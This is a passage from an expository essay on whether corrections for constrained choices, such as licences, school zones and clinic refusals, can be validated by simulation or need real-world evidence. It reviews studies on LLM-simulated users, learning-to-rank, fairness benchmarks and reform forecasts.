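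The model imitated eventual buyers well. But among people who never bought, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones, and the simulated customers spent nearly twice as much of their time weighing up the purchase. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient made its simulated customers less keen overall, but hardly narrowed the gap between its errors on non-buyers and buyers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found simulated users too cooperative, in a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people. After a refusal from the licensing office, a simulated applicant may keep asking about the rules when many real applicants would give up.

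Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, used models in both ways. Their method creates a pool of model-played survey respondents and weights them so that their combined answers match a population's totals. To test the weighting, they had GPT-4o answer 129 questions about science as 300 different people. They made some of these people the "true" population, with random weights, and removed them from the pool. They then fitted the method's weights to the population's totals on most of the questions and used them to predict the totals on the rest. The predictions explained 93 percent of the variation in those remaining totals with a pool of only ten respondents, and 99 percent with a larger pool.

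Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is unsurprising, because they had split one set of respondents at random and both parts covered the same range of opinion. The test is close to an inverse crime, since the same model produced both the truth and the material for reconstructing it. Predictions were poor in a harder version, where opinions in the pool varied less than in the true population.

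In another version, the true respondents stayed in the pool. The method could identify them when it had plenty of data. With less data, it often chose other people whose answers added up to nearly the same totals, and its predictions became only slightly worse. Accurate totals therefore don't show that a method has found the right people, which is a problem if the aim is to learn who wants a trade that the law prevents them from making.

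The researchers then used model-played respondents as stand-ins for real Americans. On the same science survey, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 in the simulated run with the least data. A different model played the respondents, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Matching the average and missing the group

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, compared individual people with language models standing in for them. They used five models to repeat six published conjoint studies, which had 13 set-ups in total. In a conjoint study, people choose between invented options, such as two election candidates, whose features vary at random. For each original participant, the researchers gave a model that person's demographic details and the same options.

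In all 13 set-ups, every model came close to the original participants in how often each single feature appeared among the chosen options. The models were less reliable on whole combinations of features, and all five clearly missed in three of the six studies. No model matched individual people's choices well enough to pass in any set-up where the researchers could check.

The models often got the direction of a feature's effect right but its size wrong. The typical error frequently exceeded 5 percentage points, about the median effect size in studies of this kind. Estimates for subgroups were even less accurate, and switching models often changed an estimate by more than its sampling error.

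Hung and colleagues treat the good results as an upper limit because the published studies may have been in the models' training data, and recall would make the imitation look better than it is. However, they avoided the most advanced models because of the cost, and stronger models might do better.

These failures matter a great deal when the law treats groups differently. Suppose a town has 100 men and 100 women. Any man may enter the licensed trade, but only 10 women, picked by lottery, may do so. Ninety of the men and 30 of the women want to enter, which is 60 percent of the town. The stand-ins match that town-wide figure exactly, but they give 60 percent for men and women alike. If the law then admits everyone, a forecast based on them would have 54 of the 90 excluded women entering, double the true number of 27.

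Getting each group's average right would not be enough either. Under the 80-and-20 rule, the simple correction failed because people who wanted the trade were more likely to hold a licence. Stand-ins could reproduce the share who want the trade and the share who hold a licence, and still get the correlation between the two wrong. The models in the conjoint studies were unreliable on joint distributions, which include correlations like this one. A designer who uses the same models as test subjects can set the correlation herself and check that the characters follow it.

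## Whether success in simulation predicts success on real data

Tests on simulated people, including those played by language models, can show that a correction finds the preferences a designer planted. Anyone who then uses the correction on real people is relying on an argument like this:

1. The correction recovers the planted preferences in a range of simulated populations.
2. The real population resembles at least one of those populations in the respects that matter.
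3. So the correction will recover the real population's preferences.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the designer can establish the first by running the simulations. The premise about resemblance is much harder to establish, because the simulated population must resemble the real one in whatever affects the correction's error, and that may not appear in any record. Suppose a licensing board's records show that 56 percent of people hold a licence and 48 percent enter the trade. A designer can build a population with exactly those figures in which about 86 percent want the trade and licences are unrelated to wishes. The simple correction gives the right answer for this population. But the 80-and-20 population also has those figures, and there the correction is 26 points too high. Since both populations match the board's records, the designer can't use the records to determine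 which one the real population resembles.

To test whether success in simulation predicts success on real data, researchers need real cases where they have some independent evidence of the right answer. Such evidence is very rare for wishes that a law suppressed. Other fields have better evidence, including a randomized experiment, expert judgements and exam results. The methods used in those fields estimate different things, but they also have to correct for a process that distorted the data.

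### The case for simulation

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulation is essential in causal machine learning, which trains models to estimate the effects of actions. This field also lacks an answer key, because a person either gets a vaccine or doesn't, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Only synthetic data contain the exact answer. They also let a researcher change one thing, such as the amount of noise, while holding everything else fixed. Results from a few real datasets may reflect the peculiarities of those datasets.

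Poinsot and colleagues tested causal normalizing flows, a method that predicts what would have happened to a particular person under different conditions. Its theory requires causes to act through smooth, reversible functions, but its errors did not rise significantly when they broke that requirement in two ways. They then trained the method on two simulated populations that produce identical records but have different right answers. Theory already implied that the method couldn't tell them apart. The experiment showed that it also kept giving the same one of the two answers, so it was badly wrong whenever the other was true. Real data could not have revealed this, because they never include what would have happened under different conditions.

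Simulation is also useful for ruling out methods. If a bug-free implementation of a correction fails on a very large simulated population that satisfies all the correction's assumptions, there is little reason to expect the correction to do better on real people. The flawed sufficient-set correction could have failed such a test on shorter choice histories.

Poinsot and colleagues accept that simulation isn't sufficient and want real experiments as well, because a designer can include only what she knows how to model, which leaves out the "unknown unknowns".

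One response is to make the simulation more realistic by fitting it to real data. Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) did this in *RealCause* because they thought the best methods on synthetic data were unlikely to be the best on real data. Their tool trains a generative model on a real dataset, then generates artificial people for whom the treatment effect is known.

Poinsot and colleagues checked the tool on a standard benchmark. In the original test, the average effect in the generated data was 0.17 away from the true value of 4.02. When they kept the same version of the dataset but changed the random seed, the average error was 0.38 and the worst was 1.77. When they kept the seed and tried 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45. A method that ranked best with one seed could also rank among the worst with another, which a researcher using a single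 seed would not have seen.

### Fitting a simulation to the data at hand

Some economists have suggested that a researcher who can't decide between methods should build a simulation from her own data and use whichever method does best in it. In *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019) tested two ways of doing this.

The *placebo* design starts with people who did not receive the treatment, such as a training course. It labels some of them as trained, favouring those who resemble the real trainees, and has each method estimate the effect of the training. The true effect is zero, because none of them took the course. The *structured* design fits statistical distributions to the recorded variables, such as education and earnings, and draws artificial people from them. The researcher can calculate the true effect from these distributions.

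Advani and colleagues worked out when such a simulation is sure to pick the better of two methods. The mean squared error of method $j$ is

$$\text{MSE}_j = b_j^2 + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n}$$

where $b_j$ is its bias, $n$ is the sample size and $\sigma_j^2/n$ is the variance of its estimates from sample to sample. The simulation is guaranteed to choose correctly only if it reproduces both methods' biases and puts their variances in the right order.

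This condition is hard to meet. If training makes people's earnings more spread out, for example, the placebo design misses the extra spread because it draws its "trainees" from untrained people. In an artificial example with this extra spread, the placebo design picked the better method in 1.9 percent of 1,000 samples and the structured design in 3 percent, while choosing at random would have been right half the time. When the spread was the same for everyone, the two designs were right in 97.6 and 100 percent of samples. In another example, people's traits affected earnings differently with and without training, which biased one of the methods. There the placebo design was right 2.3 percent of the time and the structured design 0.2 percent.

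A designer could easily make the same mistake with licences. Suppose she takes only the licence holders, whose choices reveal their wishes, and pretends that a random half of them have no licence. In the 80-and-20 population, 560 of every 1,000 people hold a licence and 480 of those enter the trade. In her test, 280 of the 560 keep their licence and 240 enter, which is 43 percent of the 560. The correction divides 43 percent by 0.5 and returns 86 percent. That is right for these 560 people but 26 points too high for the whole population, because the test left out everyone who really had no licence, and most of them don't want the trade.

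### The job-training test

Advani and colleagues then tried both designs on a real case. In the mid-1970s, an American programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave work experience to disadvantaged people chosen at random from those eligible. Comparing the men who got a place with those who didn't gives an effect of $1,794 on yearly earnings. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the men who missed out with people from national surveys to see whether statistical methods could still recover the experimental result, and very few came close.

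Advani and colleagues used these data to judge the simulations. They drew 1,000 samples, each with 100 trainees and 1,900 survey respondents, and applied seven methods to every sample. Because they had the experimental result, they could calculate each method's actual bias and variance. They then ran both kinds of simulation 1,000 times on each sample and recorded which method performed best.

The least biased method had a bias of $16. The methods chosen by the placebo design had an average bias of roughly $500, and those chosen by the structured design roughly $600. Picking a method at random would have given a bias of about $200.

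The experimental figure of $1,794 is an estimate, so a second version of the test treated the men who missed out on a place as the "trainees", which made the true effect exactly zero. A third version used a population built so that, among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone was trained was unrelated to what they would earn with or without training. The table gives the average regret from following each approach as a percentage of the regret from picking at random, so any figure below 100 is better than a random pick. The bootstrap is a much simpler procedure that resamples the original data and measures how much each method's estimates vary.

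| Criterion and version | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, original data | 259 | 318 | 85 |
| Bias, true effect of zero | 159 | 219 | 55 |
| Bias, no hidden differences | 114 | 128 | 186 |
| Mean squared error, original data | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Mean squared error, true effect of zero | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| Mean squared error, no hidden differences | 38 | 13 | 40 |

Both simulations were worse than random at choosing a method with low bias, although the difference was small in the third version. They did much better on mean squared error, because most of the differences in that score came from variance, which they reproduced well. But the bootstrap, which requires far fewer decisions from the researcher, did better still in two of the three versions. The structured design clearly beat it only in the third.

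This is a problem for entitlement corrections, because the simulations were most reliable about variance, which a large dataset reduces anyway, and less reliable about bias, which more records don't reduce. But the study covered only one training programme and seven methods, so it can't show how often fitted simulations mislead people elsewhere.

Advani and colleagues recommend applying several methods and comparing the estimates. They also mention a newer approach, *Synth-Validation* (2017), which fits several artificial populations to the same data, each with a different true effect, and chooses the method with the smallest average error across them. This approach seems better suited to entitlements, since many populations fit the same records. But the average depends on which effects the researcher includes, and the evidence for it that Advani and colleagues describe also comes from simulations.

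### Corrected clicks on a real search engine

Search engines offer a much larger test, with a correction very close to the one in the licensed trade. People tend to click on the results at the top of the page, partly because they never look at the rest. A standard model of this is

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user looks at that position}) \times P(\text{result is relevant})$$

Looking at a position has the same role here as holding a licence. Inverse propensity scoring, a common correction, divides each click by the estimated probability that the user looked. Researchers have proved that such corrections work under certain assumptions and have tested them extensively on simulated clicks, often generated by this same model.

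Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested these corrections on data from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The full dataset has 1.2 billion search sessions and about 7,000 queries whose results experts rated from 0 to 4. The researchers who released it had found that four corrections did no better overall than uncorrected training. But all their models scored worse than a random ordering, which suggested a problem with the experiment. Hager and colleagues therefore repeated it with six corrections and three uncorrected methods, training on about 1.8 million sessions.

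The table shows results for models that used the team's own numerical representations of the text. The ranking score is higher when results that the experts rated highly appear in the model's top ten, especially near the top. Click error measures how badly a model predicts clicks, and applies only to methods that predict them directly.

| What the model learns from | Correction | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click error (lower is better) |
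|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| One result at a time | Two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| One result at a time | Regression EM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| One result at a time | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Whole list | None | 7.84 | n/a |
| Whole list | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.89 | n/a |
| Whole list | Dual learning | 7.89 | n/a |
| Pairs of results | None | 8.23 | n/a |
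| Pairs of results | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | n/a |

Every correction improved click prediction, but none raised or lowered the ranking score by more than about 0.11. Changing what the model learned from had a far larger effect on the score. A random ordering scored 6.69. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores how well the words in a document match the query, reached 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks, including models that had the BM25 score as an input.

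The corrections had larger but inconsistent effects when the team used them to train the language model that reads the text. For models that learned from one result at a time, the two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, and inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.30. The best of these language models was trained without a correction and scored 8.48.

Four ways of estimating the effect of position gave similar answers, all of them large, so there was something to correct. But better click prediction is weak evidence that a correction has recovered people's preferences, for the same reason that predicting next year's Michigan job records would be.

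The experts' ratings are also an imperfect measure of what users want. Hager and colleagues point out that experts and users may find different results useful, so a correction could get closer to what users want without scoring better on the experts' ratings. Only about 13 percent of the rated queries appeared in the training data, and the experts also rated results from far down the rankings that users would rarely have seen. The team considered only the effect of position, though users' behaviour may be more complicated. They say their conclusion applies to this dataset, not to the whole field. Results were slightly better in a competition that used part of the same data, where dual learning beat uncorrected models that learned from one result at a time but barely beat those that learned from whole lists.

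In the study, years of success in simulation did not predict a reliable gain on the best independent measure available, though this doesn't prove that the corrections failed to recover users' preferences.

### Why the click corrections may have failed

One explanation is that a good search engine puts a result at the top because people will probably want it. As *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) describes, position then becomes a strong clue to relevance, and a model can rely on it instead of learning from the text.

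Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) studied the problem in *Unidentified and Confounded?* for the two-tower model, which calculates the log-odds of a click by adding a number for the position, $\theta_k$, to one for the result's relevance, $\gamma_d$. If a result only ever appears in one position, adding any amount to $\theta_k$ and subtracting it from $\gamma_d$ leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. Separating the two requires data in which the same result, or very similar ones, appear in different positions.

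Even with such data, the model can be wrong. The paper proves that the search engine's choice of positions does no harm if the model describes users' behaviour perfectly, but the choice can make the model's errors worse if they are related to position. In one simulation, the search engine ranked results using 136 features, but the correction had access to only 100 of them. The estimated effect of position was biased, and the bias grew as the order of results became less random. The same problem arises with licences if people apply because of wishes that the analyst can't see.

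Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also found a mistake in some earlier simulations in which corrections did worse when the search engine was better. The simulated search engine sorted results by the experts' own ratings, which the features available to the correction could not fully predict. The designers had therefore accidentally given the search engine information that the correction lacked. An unrealistic simulation can thus make a correction look worse than it is, as well as better.

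This work shows what could have gone wrong at Baidu, but not that it did, because its experiments were also simulations. According to the 2024 study, the data probably did separate position from relevance, because different estimates of the position effect agreed.

### Real data with two answer keys

Fairness researchers have a small dataset that allows a more direct check. It contains details of 856 students, including whether each passed an exam. Other researchers later asked people to predict from the students' details who would pass, and primed them in a way that biased their predictions against boys. The dataset therefore has a biased label and a much less biased one for the same students. The bias came from real people's judgements, though the researchers provoked it.

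Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used these data in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of fairness methods. They trained models on the biased predictions and scored them against both those predictions and the actual exam results. Fairer models were less accurate against the biased predictions, which is the trade-off fairness researchers usually report, but more accurate against the actual results. The ranking of the methods also changed, and those that did better on the usual trade-off did worse on the actual results.

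Someone who had only the biased labels, as most analysts do, would therefore have picked the wrong methods. So a real dataset without accurate labels to check against can be a worse guide than a simulation.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used the same students to test a correction in which the analyst describes the bias in a short program. For example, an applicant who can repay a loan gets one, unless a bias that affects 10 percent of people from poor neighbourhoods blocks it. A model predicts the unbiased answer, the program distorts that prediction, and training adjusts the model until the distorted predictions fit the biased records. For the licensed trade, the rule in the program would be that people who want to enter the trade do so unless they lack a licence.

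On simulated data, the correction was almost as accurate as a model trained on unbiased labels, the upper baseline. It needed the probability of bias as an input, but small errors in that number did little harm. On the student data, it beat the other corrections when scored against the actual exam results, but fell further short of the upper baseline. Adriaensen and colleagues think the data probably contained other biases that their program left out. A simpler program, which assumed that nobody received an undeserved favourable prediction, did better than the full version. They suggest there may have been too few failing students, 67 girls and 82 boys, to estimate that part of the bias well.

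A test on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The task was to predict whether a person's mouth was slightly open, using labels that human annotators had often got wrong. The correction achieved part of the improvement that came from training on cleaned labels. It did much better when it accounted for three related features, including smiling and blurriness, than when it accounted for only one.

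These results are encouraging because the correction helped with bias that no programmer had designed. But it relied on information that an entitlement analyst would rarely have. For the students, Adriaensen and colleagues assumed that the probabilities of bias were known, and such figures can come from records that have both labels. They excluded the case where the method has to learn the probabilities and the predictions together, because that case has no unique answer. In the licensed trade, the equivalent information would be the share of would-be entrants who hold a licence, which no licensing board can supply.

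### When simulated rankings carried over

The broadest comparison, *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026), tested 19 methods for estimating how an action affects different people. It used 112 datasets that combine real people's traits with simulated outcomes, and 5 datasets with real outcomes. None of the three best methods on the simulated outcomes was among the three best on the real ones.

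Part of this mismatch comes from the scoring. A researcher can compare each estimate with the person's true effect only when the outcomes are simulated. With real outcomes, she might instead check whether the people a method ranks as most responsive did respond more, as a group, than similar people left untreated. The two kinds of score can disagree even on the same data. Within the simulated datasets, the method with the smallest error in individual effects ranked, on average, between 10th and 13th on three scores of the kind used with real data. So when a simulation and a real dataset rank methods differently, the real-data score may be the misleading one. But scoring can't explain all of the mismatch, because the rankings also changed between simulated and real datasets when Panagopoulos used the same scores for both.

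The rankings carried over better in a pair of datasets from the advertising company Criteo, each with nearly 14 million records. The two share the same traits and record of who received the treatment, and differ only in whether the outcomes are real or simulated. Panagopoulos compared six methods on them. The method that came first on each dataset tied for second on the other, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would have chosen a good method, though not the best one.

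*Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) reports an even closer match. It compares the biases of four methods on data from a simulator based partly on a language model with a benchmark from the real data:

| Method | Bias in the real-data benchmark | Bias in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | −0.0012 | −0.0029 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.0243 | 0.0202 |
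| Augmented weighting | −0.0263 | −0.0302 |
| Outcome regression | −0.0343 | −0.0375 |

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of every bias and ranked the methods correctly by size of bias. A second simulator, built on an older kind of generative model, did much worse. It put the bias of inverse probability weighting at −0.1025 and got the direction of bias wrong for targeted maximum likelihood. Learning from real data was therefore not enough to make a simulator reliable. According to the paper, the comparison describes how the methods behave in the simulated setting and doesn't independently confirm the real effect.

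Methods may rank the same on real data as in simulation even when the size of their errors changes. The correction in *ProbLog4Fairness* outperformed the other methods on both simulated data and real student data, but was further from the upper baseline on the student data. Likewise, the survey method based on language models made larger errors on real Americans than in its simulated test, although the two tests used different models.

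In several of these cases, the simulation predicted real performance well because it included what caused the methods' errors. The designs that Advani and colleagues tested could predict variance because it depends largely on the sample size and the spread of the data, which a designer can copy. The same designs led to almost perfect choices when earnings were equally spread in both groups, as the placebo design assumes, and almost always to wrong ones when they weren't. The Criteo simulation kept the real record of who received the treatment. The student correction used good information about the bias it was supposed to remove.

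Whether success in simulation predicts success on real data depends largely on how people get the entitlement. If officials allot licences by lottery, the designer can build that rule into the simulation, and success there is fairly good evidence that the correction will work on the real population. If people apply for licences, the designer has to guess how holding a licence relates to wanting to enter. If a board reports that 56 percent of people are licensed and 48 percent enter, the designer could simulate many populations that fit those records perfectly, and the correction's error could be anywhere from zero to about 38 points depending on the population chosen.

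## What evidence about a real population must be added

A simulation can't settle what the people without a licence want. An analyst needs facts about them, or about people very like them.

A register of licences or refusals shows who had access to an option, and a change in the law shows what people do once they gain access. A survey can include people whom no reform has reached, though they face no consequences for their answers. A forecast made before a reform is a real test because it can turn out to be wrong. Each of these sources supplies part of the information about preferences and constraints that is known in a simulation but missing for a real population.

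### Hidden refusals at dialysis clinics

Agarwal and Somaini's study of kidney dialysis in California shows how much an analyst can learn without records of refusals. People with kidney failure typically need dialysis two or three times a week, for three to four hours each time. Medicare, the American public insurer, covers nearly all of them, so prices have little effect on where they go. But clinics have a limited number of machines and staff, and may turn patients away. The data cover about 550 clinics and more than 40,000 people who began treatment between 2015 and 2018. They record where each person started treatment, but not which clinics had turned them away.

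The choice-set shifter is how busy a clinic was when the patient needed a place, compared with its own normal level. A clinic that usually treats 100 people and now has 105 has less room for another, but the five extra patients probably don't make it a worse place to go for the next few years. The preference shifter is distance from home. Patients care about distance because they make the trip so often, and the study assumes that clinics don't care about it.

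Comparing each clinic with its own normal level was important because, in the raw patient numbers, clinics seemed to take more new patients when they were busier. This happened because a growing clinic has both more patients and more arrivals. Agarwal and Somaini therefore estimated a target for each clinic from its patient numbers over time, and used the gap between the actual number and the target.

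Temporary rises in caseload affected where new patients started, which would not happen if every clinic were open to every patient. On an average day, about one clinic in 20 took a new patient. Each patient above the target lengthened the time until the clinic took its next new patient by about 1.6 percent, so a typical fluctuation of four patients lengthened it by about 7 percent. Patients also travelled further when the clinics within five miles of home were busier than usual.

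Both patterns would also appear if patients avoided crowded clinics. Agarwal and Somaini think this unlikely because the crowding doesn't last. The correlation between a clinic's excess caseload in one year and the next is only 0.06. Clinics might also have made patients wait instead of refusing them, but even a few days' delay in starting dialysis can be dangerous.

They then estimated patients' preferences and clinics' decisions together, and found that a patient's first-choice clinic would accept them only 59.1 percent of the time. Coverage by a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of Medicare, raised a patient's chance of being accepted as much as having 27 fewer patients at the clinic would.

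### What the simpler models got wrong

Agarwal and Somaini compared this model with one that assumes every clinic was open to everyone within 50 miles. The second model makes the largest clinics look the most desirable, although some of their patients are there because another clinic refused them. It underestimates demand for clinics that turn many people away and overestimates demand for the ones that take them in. It also undervalues clinics in general, putting the average value of a chain-owned clinic, relative to treatment elsewhere, at 2.4 miles of travel, compared with 5.3 in the full model. It overstates how much individual tastes vary.

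A simpler correction keeps every clinic open in the model and adds caseload to the utility function as something patients dislike. The caseload estimate had the expected sign, with patients disliking each extra patient as much as 0.04 more miles of travel. But the other estimates barely changed, and the value of a chain-owned clinic was still 2.4.

The quick fix also incorrectly predicts who leaves. A clinic that becomes less attractive loses patients who were nearly indifferent between it and another clinic, while one that becomes stricter can lose patients who strongly preferred it. In the full model these two groups often ended up at different clinics, but the quick fix does not distinguish between them. Similarly, a cut in bartenders' pay drives out the women who only slightly preferred bar work, while a ban also removes those who most wanted to do it.

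### What the dialysis study has to assume

These estimates are right only if both shifters meet the conditions in Agarwal and Somaini's general model. For example, temporary crowding must not affect what patients want, and distance must not affect whom clinics accept.

To get numbers, Agarwal and Somaini also assume that the unrecorded influences on a clinic's decision follow a bell curve. They estimate that those influences have a standard deviation equivalent to about 37 patients, while a clinic's caseload typically fluctuates by only about four. On such a curve, a fluctuation of that size changes someone's chance of acceptance by at most 4.5 percentage points. The data therefore show what happens when clinics become slightly more or less strict, but estimates for a world without refusals depend mostly on the assumed curve. The two tests are good evidence that clinics turn people away,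 but the figure of 59.1 percent is much less secure, and the data contain no refusals to check it against.

### Legal changes as choice-set shifters

For a legal entitlement, the obvious choice-set shifter is a difference in how the law treats similar people. The analyst will usually also need a preference shifter, such as pay or distance to work. It is harder to find a legal difference that changes only access.

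People just above and just below an eligibility cut-off should have similar tastes, but people can also learn about their options from the cut-off itself. In 2014, Boston began using tiers based on test results to help decide which public schools each family could apply to. The city's website also showed families each school's tier, which the old brochures had not (Pathak and Shi, 2018, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*). A school that just made it into a higher tier could therefore become both open to more families and more attractive to them.

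If a country opens a trade one region at a time, the analyst can compare the early regions with those still waiting. The comparison fails if the early regions volunteered because more of their residents wanted the work, or if people in the waiting regions start to want it after seeing their neighbours do well in the trade.

**Differences between jurisdictions.** A state may keep a ban because its voters dislike the activity, so lower demand there can reflect taste as well as law. People can also avoid a restriction by crossing a border. *Are Marijuana and Alcohol Substitutes?* cites evidence that young adults travel to places where they are old enough to buy alcohol, and that people drive to the next county when theirs bans Sunday liquor sales. An analyst who assumes that these people could not buy alcohol will give them the wrong choice set.

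Records of refused applications are direct evidence that people wanted an option and couldn't have it. Suppose the real population resembles the 80-and-20 one, in which 12 percent of people want the trade but have no licence. If half of them applied and were refused, the records raise the lower limit on the share who want the trade from 48 to 54 percent. The upper limit stays at 92 percent, because people who expect a refusal may never apply. Even when nothing stops them, people don't always apply for what they would accept. Pathak and Shi note that Boston students often enrol in schools they could have listed on their applications but didn't. A refusal can also stop someone wanting the option, so a later survey might record her as uninterested.

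Some reforms change several things at once. Legalising marijuana, for example, affects prices, access and attitudes, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. In *Marijuana on Main Street?*, Jacobi and Sovinsky separate access from preferences and find that the people with access are not a random sample of the population. They forecast that legalisation would raise use by 48 percent, to 19.4 percent of people. Because legalisation would also remove the stigma of breaking the law, that increase doesn't measure how many people already want marijuana but can't get it.

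### A right to choose a hospital

*Free to choose?* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, 2016) used a change in the rules of England's National Health Service (NHS) to separate patients' preferences from the limits on their choices. Before 2006, local health authorities had contracts with a few hospitals, and most patients had to use one of those. From January 2006, patients referred to a hospital had a right to choose from at least five. Treatment was free throughout.

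The study covers 32,714 patients who needed heart bypass surgery, at 28 or 29 hospitals. It compares January 2004 to March 2005 with January 2007 to March 2008. Gaynor and colleagues left out the months in between because the government introduced the right in stages, starting with a choice of two hospitals, and then needed time to make it work. In their model, the referring doctor could narrow the list before the reform, and the patient chose from the whole list afterwards. The model uses the same patients' weights on distance, waiting time and a hospital's death rate in both periods, so it attributes the change in behaviour to the change in choice sets.

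Gaynor and colleagues estimate that the average patient had no choice before the reform, and that sicker patients had slightly more. Afterwards, demand at the average hospital was five times more responsive to the quality of care. In their summary, *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, they estimate that the right to choose was worth as much to the average patient as a journey 15 kilometres shorter. They also credit the reform with saving about three lives a year. But patients travelled about 35 kilometres on average both before and after the reform, so an analyst who looked only at distances would have concluded that it had no effect.

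The weak point is information, because the reform came with a website that compared hospitals' performance. A patient who learns that one hospital has a higher death rate may avoid it even if her list of hospitals hasn't changed. In a 2012 draft, Gaynor and colleagues modelled the same reform by keeping the list of hospitals fixed and letting the weight on quality change. The later version separates preference from constraint by assuming that the weights stayed fixed. It is plausible that patients' wish to survive surgery stayed the same, but less plausible that their knowledge of where they were most likely to survive did.

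The date of a reform may also be a poor guide to when access changes. According to *The Choice Gap*, a report from IHPN, a trade body for independent healthcare providers, NHS patients still can't always use their right to choose, more than two decades after choice became official policy.

### Forecasting a reform before it happens

Gaynor and colleagues estimated their model using data from after the reform, so its fit to those data is not a forecast. A stricter test would estimate preferences from earlier records only, publish a prediction, and then compare it with later records. That test would have revealed the simple correction's error in the 80-and-20 population.

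Pathak and Shi (2014) forecast how Boston families would choose schools after the city changed which ones they could rank. Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and families ranked the schools in their own zone and any within a mile of home. The 2014 plan gave each address its own list. For a typical applicant to the younger of the two entry grades, it removed 16 schools, kept nine and added three. Pathak and Shi published their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* before they could see how families had chosen, so they couldn't try several models and report whichever one matched.

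One study tested two standard choice models against a rule of thumb that most families prefer schools in a better tier and, within a tier, schools closer to home. It compared predictions of how far children would travel and how many would be left without a place, among other outcomes. The models did not consistently predict better than the rule, which did just as well in one of the two grades.

The models mainly had difficulty predicting who would apply. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants instead, the models consistently predicted better than the rule. Re-estimating the models on the new choices hardly improved their accuracy, which is fairly good evidence that families' preferences stayed much the same while their options changed.

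A forecast about an entitlement could fail for the same reason. If many young people move to a town just as it opens a trade, more people may enter it than the analyst predicted, even if she was right about what the original residents wanted. She should score her forecast twice, once as published and once recalculated with the actual population. She should also expect some error even when no rules change. In a trial run on 2013, when Boston's rules hadn't changed, the models' 95 percent intervals contained the actual outcome only about 70 percent of the time.

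The Boston plan mostly took options away, which makes it an easier test than lifting a ban. Only about 10 percent of families' top five choices under the new plan were schools they couldn't have picked under the old one. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues had the harder task of forecasting how commuters would use San Francisco's new rail system, which had not yet opened. Pathak and Shi know of no study between McFadden's and their own that published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them.

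### Asking people what they would choose

When no reform is coming, the analyst can ask people what they would do if the law allowed it. Their answers contain some information, as the written instructions did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, but the people in that experiment knew exactly what they were being offered. Someone who has never been allowed to tend bar may not have thought about it, and may say she would do it because the answer commits her to nothing. She may also exaggerate to encourage a reform, or deny wanting something illegal.

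The analyst can check for exaggeration among people who already have the option. Suppose she surveys 1,000 people from the 80-and-20 population. Everyone who wants to enter the trade says so, but so do a quarter of those who don't. So 70 percent say they want to enter, when only 60 percent do. Among the 560 licence holders, she can compare answers with behaviour. Of the 80 who haven't entered the trade, 20 said they wanted to. If she assumes that people without a licence exaggerate at the same rate, she can correct their answers and recover the true 60 percent.

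That assumption may be wrong, because licence holders know what the work is like and other people may be guessing. If half, rather than a quarter, of the uninterested people without a licence say yes, her corrected figure is about 71 percent. Her survey is still useful, because its weaknesses differ from those of a correction based on choices. If the two methods disagree widely, at least one of their assumptions is false.

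### Varying the assumed constraint

An analyst who can't find out how access relates to wishes can show how much the answer depends on it. In the licensed trade, 48 percent of people enter and 44 percent have no licence. If $r$ is the share of people without a licence who want the trade, and people act on their wishes, then

$$\text{share who want the trade} = 48\% + 44\% \times r$$

| Assumed value of $r$ | Share of everyone who want the trade |
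|---|---|
| 0% (nobody without a licence wants it) | 48% |
| 14% (only the refused applicants do) | 54% |
| 27% (the truth in the 80-and-20 population) | 60% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 86% (the same as licence holders) | 86% |
| 100% | 92% |

The simple correction is one row of this table. Reporting the whole table shows which decisions depend on the missing fact. A careers service that must recommend one job to everyone should recommend the trade if more than half of people want it, which is true whenever $r$ is above about 5 percent. The refused applications alone show that $r is at least 14 percent, so the service should recommend the trade. If the service advises only people without a licence, it needs to know whether $r$ is above 50 percent, and the refusals aren't enough to determine that.

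The same approach works for assumptions that are harder to see. In *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, Jiafeng Chen (2025) restates standard demand models as claims about what would have happened in each market under other conditions. Predicting how one market would respond with these models requires assuming that certain changes have the same effect in every market, on some suitable scale. Chen argues that spelling out such restrictions may lead to informative sensitivity analyses. An analyst who uses one town's reform to forecast another's could let the effect differ between them by 5 or 10 points and report how much the forecast changes. Pathak and Shi's experience suggests doing the same for the number and type of applicants.

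### The claim that each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Simulations only | The correction works if these assumptions hold. |
| Records of entry and licences | Between 48 and 92 percent of this population want the trade, if people act on their wishes. |
| The same records, plus refused applications | At least 54 percent want it, on the same condition. |
| Entry records, plus proof that officials allotted licences by lottery | This share of the population want the trade under the present law. |
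| Entry records, plus a choice-set shifter and a preference shifter | This is how wishes and access are related over the range that the shifters cover, if each shifter changed nothing else. |
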